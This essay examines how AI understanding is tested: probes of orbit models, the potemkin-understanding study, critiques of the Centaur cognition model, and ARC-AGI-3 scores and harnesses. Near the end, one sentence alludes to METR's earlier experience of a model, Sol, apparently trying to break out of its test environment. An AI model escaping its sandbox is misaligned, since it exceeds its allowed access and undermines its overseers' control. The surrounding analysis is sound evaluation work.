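The probe of the input is the important control because it shows that the force could not simply be read from the positions. The model's own processing had therefore made the force easier to extract. The result got worse as the researchers retrained more of the model.

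They also found that after full retraining, activity in the deeper layers bore little resemblance to the original. Information about a planet's speed and distance had declined, but information about mass had not. They attribute this to the retraining data, in which the star always had the same mass. With so little variety, the model could reduce its errors without keeping the quantities that Newton's law requires.

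This is a good explanation for the poor results on our own solar system, which has only one star. It is less convincing for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the systems in that retraining had stars ranging from half to five times the Sun's mass.

Retraining can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues studied networks trained to predict a simulated supernova, none of which had learned to predict it well. A probe of the best unaltered network estimated the gas's internal energy with an average error of 140%. After full retraining, the error was 18%. The network had learned the energy from the new task, so the lower error was little evidence of what it had learned before.

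### What a probe shows about use

The probe's success does not show that the orbit model had learned Newton's law. The researchers fitted a formula to the probe's output and found a term in 1/r² plus a remainder that depended on the distance and the star's mass. Newton's law multiplies the masses and has no remainder, so the formula is at best an approximation of it.

There is also a simpler way for information about force to end up in a model that predicts orbits. Suppose a planet's coordinate along one axis is 0, then 10, and that the model correctly predicts 19 for the next observation. The planet moved 10 units and then 9, so its speed along that axis fell by 1 unit per interval. In general,

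acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time between observations)²

Force is mass times acceleration, so any model that accurately predicts the next position has most of what a probe needs to work out the force, even if it doesn't compute the force to make the prediction. The control with input positions does not rule this out, because the input does not include the model's prediction. Kepler's predictions would have passed a similar test, since a planet that follows his ellipses accelerates exactly as Newton's law requires.

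To show that the model uses the force it represents, researchers would have to change that force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match. If they increased it, the planet's predicted path should bend more sharply towards the star. The taxi experiments include a test of this kind, but Internò and colleagues' comparison relies on reading the force, not on changing it. Vafa and colleagues similarly argue that an ordinary probe cannot show which description of the world a model relies on if several can be read from the same activity.

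Probes can mislead in other ways. A powerful probe may learn to solve the task itself, which is why both groups relied mainly on simple ones, but a simple probe may miss information stored in a complicated form. Results also depend on how the probe is scored. The 2024 taxi study reported that a probe correctly identified the taxi's location from the shortest-route model in 91% of cases, yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of that model's intersections. The figures are not directly comparable, since the first counts moments during rides and the second counts intersections, but a reader who saw only the 91% would have expected a good map.

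Retraining at least tests whether a model can apply what it has learned to a new problem, which probes do not. Newton's law had the advantage over Kepler's patterns that it could be applied to new problems. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test that avoids the objection about damage because it does not change the weights. They gave three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions from an orbit, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor, although such models had been trained on a great deal of text about gravity. But the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise that the law applied.

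## Defining a concept without being able to apply it

Teachers ask students to define a concept because a student who can define it can usually use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct definition is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model. They call it "potemkin understanding" when a model correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person, but still misunderstands the concept. The name refers to Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

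### Why a short exam works for people

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is enough to test people's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher can find the mistake with very few questions.

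To make this exact, they define X as the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function that gives each string a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it is not:

f: X → {0, 1}

One interpretation, f*, is correct. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold, and Fₗ is the set that language models might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following is true:

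if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Anyone who judges all the strings in S correctly therefore has the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on all of S but disagrees with it on some other string. The exam is a valid test for models if Fₗ = Fₕ. (It would be enough for every interpretation in Fₗ to be in Fₕ as well.)

Suppose X consists of ten poems, some of them haikus. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to sort them into haikus and other poems. If people only ever hold three interpretations (the correct one, the 5-8-5 one, and one that counts any three-line poem as a haiku), then a single question about a 5-8-5 poem is a complete exam, because only somebody with the correct interpretation will say that it is not a haiku. But if a model could hold any of the 1,024 interpretations, the same correct answer would still leave 512.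 After nine correct answers, two would remain, and they would classify the tenth poem differently.

This is the plus and quus problem again, with an explanation of why it seldom troubles teachers. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's exam score predicts its score on other questions from the same source, but not that it predicts success at using the concept in other ways.

### A rhyme scheme explained and then broken

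In their first example, the researchers asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth.

Mancoridis and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". They report that GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

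GPT-4o could thus explain the rule and recognise that the two words did not rhyme, but it did not use these abilities when it chose the word. "Soft" sounds more like "frost" and "lost", so the nearby lines may have influenced the choice. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. That is probably too strong, since someone in a hurry might write a bad rhyme and notice it later. But a person who had just explained the scheme would normally check the word against it.

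### Thirty-two concepts

To find out how common such failures are, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one and judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions to be correct. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, they then gave it three kinds of task:

- classifying a given text or game as an example of the concept or not
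- writing a new example that met certain constraints
- editing something so that it became an example, or stopped being one.

The published failure rates for classification are twice the actual error rates. The researchers doubled them because guessing would give 50% errors, and they wanted a rate of 1 to mean performance no better than guessing. They did not double the rates for the other two tasks. The table gives the share of wrong answers without any doubling:

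| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models fail in this way.

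The averages also combine very different results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to write an example in game theory. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so a figure for one model in one field is based on at most 12 answers. About four-fifths of the edits came from game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects performance in that field.

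Some of the writing tasks also required more than the concept. In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, the players choose between actions at random, with probabilities that give neither player a reason to change. A model might have to invent a game in which Player 1 takes Action 1 with a probability of 0.3. For Player 2 to choose at random as well, both of her actions must earn her the same on average. If they earn her a and b when Player 1 takes Action 1, and c and d when he takes Action 2, then

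0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

Payoffs of a = 8, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 5 satisfy this, because both sides equal 3.8. A student could define the equilibrium perfectly and still fail to find such numbers. As with addition, a wrong answer may therefore come from a mistake in applying the rule rather than from not knowing it.

Classification requires less calculation, but its answer key is less certain for psychological biases. The models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these questions wrong but only 9% of those on game theory, where the definitions are exact. Some of the errors on biases may be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists.

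A model can also learn a definition almost word for word. Textbooks and websites repeatedly define "haiku" in similar terms, so pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the definition, much as it rewards recall of test questions that appear in its training data. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried a stricter exam, which a model passed only if it also classified some examples correctly. Even then, performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. This partly answers the objection that their exam was too easy, although the extra questions were all of one type.

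### Whether a model accepts its own examples

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it might have a consistent but slightly wrong interpretation, like the person who believes haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or its answers might not fit any single interpretation. To tell these apart, the researchers asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept.

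This test needs no answer key because it compares the model only with itself. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but about 2% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write out reasoning before they answer. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself 52% of the time, so it judged its own examples no better than chance.

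A model can be consistent and still be wrong, just as someone who thinks haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would accept all of their own poems. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, yet it got more than half of the edits wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often contradicted itself but wrote the best examples. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that incoherence, as well as misunderstanding, causes the failures. Their results support this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for DeepSeek-R1, a consistent misunderstanding or trouble with the tasks is more plausible.

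They also built an automatic test of whether a model agrees with itself. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, they asked it to write five related questions, answer them, and then grade its own answers. They also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers, so that it couldn't pass by approving everything.

In one case, Claude correctly said that two people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather, and answered that the two people were third cousins. When Claude graded this answer, it wrongly rejected it. The grandfathers' parents are the great-great-grandparents of both people, so the two people are third cousins.

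Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the test needs no human grader, because when a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. The test misses cases in which a model approves a wrong answer, so they treat the result as a lower bound. The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which the paper doubles and reports as 0.62.

The argument shows that a mistake occurred, but not necessarily that the concept was misunderstood. Under the instructions, the grader could accept an answer only if all of it, including the reasoning, was completely correct, so an arithmetic slip would also count as a mistake. The expected grade can also be wrong if the model fails to introduce an error when asked to. This might help explain why o3-mini, which almost always agreed with its own examples, still had a rate of 33% on this test.

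### The missing comparison with people

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the failure rates look larger and harder to interpret. This is a fair complaint about presentation, but the post also halves the rates for writing and editing, which were never doubled, so its corrected table understates how often the models failed at those tasks.

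Its objection about people is more serious. Students often memorise definitions and standard problems without being able to apply them, and many people can write a haiku but could not define one well. Mancoridis and colleagues say, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they found, but they did not test people on the same tasks.

Without that comparison, we cannot tell how far the models' errors differ from human ones. If people who define a concept correctly also fail 40% of the time when they write examples, then a correct definition is not reliable evidence of understanding in people either, and the experiment reveals a weakness in using definitions as a test rather than a weakness in the models. The critic doubts that people would do so badly and accepts the results as some evidence that language models generalise poorly. That seems right. There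 is good evidence that these models fail to apply definitions they can state, but the claim that they fail in ways people never do rests on a few examples.

### Predicting choices without the instructions

Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. Like the researchers who gave RoBERTa nonsense sentences, they removed information that a model should need to score well.

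Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur in *Nature* in July 2025. They made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) explains that each prompt is a written record of one person's session, and that the training penalises only the predictions of that person's choices.

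Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, notes that Binz and colleagues originally claimed to have the first true unified model of human cognition, but moderated the claim when they published. The comment argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

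Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, which first appeared online in December 2025, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens. They see how leafy and branchy a tree is, press I to plant it or J to reject it, and find out how many points they earned and what the other choice would have earned. Liu and Ding changed the prompts in three ways:

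| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The record of the trials | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instructions | An order always to output J, then the record | 4 of 4 |
| No context | Only the sequence of choices, such as J, J, I | 2 of 4 |

They argue that a model that understood the task should do no better than chance without the instructions and always answer J when given the misleading ones. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues rather than an understanding of the instructions.

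In all four tasks, however, Centaur's predictions were significantly less accurate in each of the three conditions than with the original prompt. Without the right instructions, it beat an ordinary Llama model on only two tasks. Liu and Ding accept that Centaur is sensitive to context, but suggest that the original prompts may have helped simply because they resembled its training data.

(Some press accounts are inaccurate about the misleading instruction. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. Liu and Ding's instruction was always to output J, and they measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, right or wrong.)

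The result for the bare sequence of choices is the easiest to explain without any understanding of the task. Suppose a participant repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A model that has learned only this habit has an average penalty of

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

compared with ln 2, or 0.69, for guessing between two options. Xie and Zhu had already argued, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns in people's choices. They also found that it did worse than the specialised models on some tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

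The other two conditions are weaker evidence. The record of the garden task includes the trees, the choices and the points, so a careful reader could work out most of the task without instructions. Liu and Ding added the misleading order to rule out this kind of inference, but a model could understand the order and still ignore it. Centaur's training penalised it for predicting people wrongly, never for disobeying an order. If a record shows a person repeatedly pressing I, the best prediction is that they will sometimes press I in future, whatever the instruction at the top.

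A better test would use instructions that change what people do. Experimenters could tell one group to collect points and another to avoid them, then ask the model to predict each group's choices on the first few trials, before it could infer the goal from earlier choices.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the findings but received no response before publication, and they do not appear to have published a reply since. The article notes that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with new participants and new scenarios. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science he thinks four tasks are too few to refute the broader research programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

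### Hiding what the participants saw

In August 2026, Oh and Gobet published a larger test. They trained smaller models on the same data as Centaur. In the prompts for 27 experiments, they removed the instructions and replaced the details of each trial with vague words, so that "a big black square" might become "a shape" and a number of points might become "some points". The format of the record stayed the same. If the models relied only on the format and the sequence of choices, these changes should have made little difference.

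They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. With k options, guessing has an average penalty of ln k, so they calculated

retention = (ln k − penalty with the changed prompt) / (ln k − penalty with the original prompt)

Retention is 1 if the change costs nothing and 0 if the model falls to the level of guessing. The averages for eight models were:

| Prompt | Retention |
|---|---|
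| Original | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of the trials hidden as well | −0.12 |
| Only the choices, with a minimal list of options | −0.26 |

The small loss without instructions agrees with Liu and Ding's result. But the collapse after that counts against their broader conclusion, because it shows that the models had been using what participants saw and the feedback they received. Sequences of choices alone were enough for good predictions in some experiments, including two that Xie and Zhu had tested, but not on average.

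A model that had only lost information could guess and score 0. The negative scores mean that the models put too much probability on the wrong choices, so the vague wording must also have misled them. But part of the drop may be because the models in Oh and Gobet's study had never seen such prompts in training.

A further experiment avoids this problem because it only changes the order of the earlier trials. In one task, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and the sets of objects are unrelated. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions. In another task, people choose between money now and more money later, and each offer depends on the previous answer. Shuffling did change the predictions in this task. The models had learned to use order where it matters and largely ignore it where it doesn't, although the experiment compared only two tasks.

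Oh and Gobet recommend using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see how far a theory could still improve. They do not claim that the models explain how people think. Even the models' use as estimates is limited, because only three of the 14 fine-tuned models did better on 18 new experiments than Qwen3-14B, the best model without such training. All 14 did better than Qwen3-14B on new participants in the experiments used for training.

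## ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games with unstated rules

Oh and Gobet's models performed worse on new experiments than on new participants. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence tests should measure success on unfamiliar tasks. With unlimited practice or built-in knowledge, a system can become highly skilled at one task yet remain unable to learn another. He therefore proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for its prior knowledge and how much the tasks differ from its earlier experience.

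Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge of a board game and reach the same level of play, one after 50 matches and the other after 5 million. A tournament between them would not reveal that the first learned far more efficiently. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word.

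Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around this idea. Its third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games whose rules the player has to discover. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

### Learning a game without instructions

Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player can press one of five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though each game allows only some of these. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes give no advantage. Nobody explains what the shapes are, what the controls do or how to win. Players find out they have completed a level when the next one appears.

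The designers avoid letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They assume only basic knowledge of objects, shapes, physics and agents, such as the fact that a hidden object still exists.

In the public game s5i5, a player has to learn how selecting certain cells changes the coloured mechanisms on the grid. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, includes notes that Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, wrote while playing the game. Astra recorded that the cell at (49, 18) rotates something. It also wrote "14+" for the cell at (59, 11) and "9−" for the cell at (39, 4), which appear to mean that the first lengthens the mechanism of colour 14 and the second shortens the mechanism of colour 9.

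By the eighth level, Astra was keeping track of a rotation and the lengths of the mechanisms. One of its plans was to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, and then retract mechanism 8 to length 1. The plan extends mechanism 8 before retracting it, which suggests that the order of the moves mattered as well as the final lengths.

The player also has to work out the goal. If a level ends when a red bar touches a blue square, the player cannot yet tell whether the bar had to touch that square, reach that length or point in that direction. Later levels change the layout and combine earlier rules with new ones, so they can separate these possibilities, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

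### How actions become a score

A program can complete some levels without working out any rules. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination by chance, and the winner scored 12.58%. Random play completes the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts.

ARC Prize therefore scores players by how few actions they need. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper median as the baseline, for example the third-best of five. If the baseline is h actions and the model needs a actions, then

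level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

The action count includes exploratory actions as well as those that solve the level. On a level with a baseline of 20 actions, a model that explores for 10 actions and then solves the level in 20 more actions gets a score of (20/30)², or 44%. A model that needs 100 actions gets 4%.

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. In a game with six levels, the last level counts for 6/21 of the total, or 29%, and the first for 5%. Efficient play on one level can offset slow play on another, but the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

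To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible because a solution that slow would earn less than 4% anyway. This is true of that level, but the stopped model also can't play later levels, where it might have done better.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI estimated from the logs of the public games that the average tester would score 48%.

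### Scores in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps a further 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

When the test came out, the best score was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten players. ARC Prize adopted the more lenient median in April, and its revised paper puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Scores on the semi-private games then rose quickly:

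| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026, revised in April | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It controls what the model can see and remember, which tools it has, how it plans and when it is called (*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, 2026). The first three scores in the table come from the minimal set-up that ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

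### What the two harnesses remember

A model's weights do not change while it plays, so it learns a game only from the record of what has happened so far. Its score therefore depends heavily on what the harness keeps in that record.

Suppose a model presses two switches and works out in its private reasoning that a gate opens only if it presses the left one first. On the next turn, the Standard harness shows the model its earlier moves and visible notes but not its private reasoning. If the model did not write the rule in its notes, it has to work out the rule again.

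According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold about 42 grids at one character per cell. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of another game.

The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning from one turn to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. When the conversation gets long, it replaces older material with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

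| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Without reasoning effort, the adapter should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game. ARC Prize did not report the effects of the two features separately.

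With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model that does not reason privately has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

### The model or the model with its memory

OpenAI argues that the Standard harness tests its models under conditions they were not built for, because OpenAI trains and deploys them with their reasoning retained. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. In one of these games, Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first level with the official one.

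OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable because the human players could remember what they had worked out a minute earlier. A test of learning depends on this kind of memory far more than an ordinary examination does, since a system that loses its conclusions cannot build on them.

The Standard harness is still useful because it measures whether a model can decide what will matter later and write it down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. According to its testing policy, the two harnesses test different things, and ARC Prize reports their scores separately.

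Astra's 99.9% depended on both the model and its memory management. With the same two features, the older Sol scored 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. A reader comment by intenex quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would score about 30% with this kind of harness, apparently on the private games. On that estimate, changing the model raised the score by about 70 points, while changing Astra's harness raised it by 37. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, which is misleading because both the model and the harness differed.

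Chollet distinguishes between kinds of harness. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that are available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledges that this may put some companies at a disadvantage and asks for settings and costs to be reported clearly. (OpenAI's comparison with Opus 5 has another problem, because Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.16% from the semi-private ones.)

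A test of a harness from Duke University, developed on three public games, supports the concern about specialised harnesses. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, TR87, but the score on BP35 was 0% with or without it. The harness let the model run code to search its own history, which sounds like a general form of memory, so it can be hard to tell from a harness's features whether it will help only with certain games.

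### How new a game is to a model

A high score is evidence of learning only if the player did not already know the game. The simplest alternative explanation is recall, which ARC Prize demonstrates with a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 using that harness. This score almost certainly comes from the public games, since *Schema* (2026) notes that ARC Prize has not released the other games for general academic use. It is therefore weaker evidence of learning than Astra's result.

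Keeping games private makes recall less likely, though ARC Prize accepts a small risk of leaks from the semi-private set because it tests companies' models over the internet. But a private game can still resemble games the model has practised. ARC Prize checks for similarity between its own games by comparing the lengths of the programs that solve them. If L(A) and L(B) are the lengths of separate solutions to games A and B, and L(A, B) is the length of one program that solves both, the games are probably too similar when

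L(A, B) ≤ ½ [L(A) + L(B)]

Suppose solving each game takes 300 lines of code. If one program of 300 lines could solve both, the pair would fail the test. If the joint program needed 400 lines, the pair would pass, even though sharing code would save 200 lines.

This rule shows how much one ARC game would help with another. In principle, the same comparison could show how much a model's training helps with a game, and so how new the game is to that model, if the training material took the place of game A. But only the developer knows what that material was, and nobody can write out the shortest solution to everything in it.

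A model may also have practised the format without seeing the rules of a private game. A developer could generate thousands of games on coloured grids and reward the model for winning them. The model might learn to try each control once, watch for a counter and treat the opening level as a tutorial. These habits would help with new rules, just as practice with some functions helped with others in Yuan and colleagues' work.

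ARC Prize thinks something similar happened with its two earlier tests, whether or not developers intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on grids of numbers, it did not tell the model in the prompt which colours the numbers stood for. In its reasoning, the model still identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the code ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but it does not show how much that material raised the model's score.

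People also bring habits from other games, so such practice would not make a high score meaningless. Chollet's definition takes experience into account, but the action count starts only when the private game begins. If a model needed millions of practice games before it could learn a new one in 20 moves, its efficiency would look much lower once those games were included.

ARC Prize does not say in its post on Astra whether OpenAI trained the model on similar games, and the rapid rise in scores is not enough to tell. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said in advance that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, but his foundation's paper warns that training on many lookalike games could also raise scores.

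A better check would use games made after the model's training, with both new rules and a new format. If the model lost most of its advantage without grids, practice with the format would be a likely reason. If it learned the new games just as quickly, that explanation would be much weaker.

### What failures and notes reveal

A model may fail a game because it has a poor memory, has trouble seeing the grid or can't work out the rules. ARC Prize argues that Opus 4.6's success on TR87 with the Duke harness shows that reading the grid was not what held the models back. That is convincing for TR87, but Opus 4.6 failed BP35 with both set-ups, so those results don't show why it failed.

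*DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much of the difficulty is visual by rewriting the logic of five public games as short strings of text. People were more efficient than models on the original games, but no longer so on the text versions. Part of the models' weakness on the originals may have been in handling space and images, not in discovering rules. The comparison is rough because some of the original puzzles depend on space and have no exact equivalent in text.

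Successful runs can be more informative. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. Neither random search nor a stored list of moves could produce that result in games Astra had never seen.

Astra's notes are further evidence, although a model can describe one method and use another, as Claude did with its sums. In the Standard harness, however, the notes are available to Astra on later turns, so they are more likely to affect its play. One could test this by changing a control's position in the notes and checking whether Astra then selects the wrong cell, much as Beckmann and colleagues changed positions inside the taxi model. ARC Prize does not report such an experiment.

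ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened. This comparison is more direct evidence of a world model than a high score, because a wrong model of the patrols would make wrong predictions. ARC Prize attributes the PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had no such help. It also saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the test environment, which was worth checking after METR's experience with Sol.

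The efficiency measure counts only actions in the game, not computation. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra used its moves more efficiently than most players but cost much more per game.

### Whether Astra's score means AGI

OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cited the ARC-AGI-3 score, according to Information Age. An expert quoted in the same article asked which people such systems are supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools and memory. OpenAI has also defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the game scores don't show whether Astra meets that definition (EconoTimes, 2026).

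Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra impressive and took its symbolic notes as support for his long-standing view that AI needs explicit models of the world. Forrester criticises Marcus for replacing a definition of AGI he had helped to write with a list of ten demands, some of which it considers closer to superintelligence.

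ARC Prize considers Astra a major advance but is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to Chollet's approach, that a test built around one kind of puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

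That objection is weaker against the narrower claim that Astra learned the rules of these games. If understanding is a kind of ability, then working out unfamiliar controls, inferring the goal and applying both to harder levels is good evidence that a player understands a game. This evidence does not establish that Astra could learn a trade or a language as efficiently as a person, which ARC Prize's definition of AGI would require.
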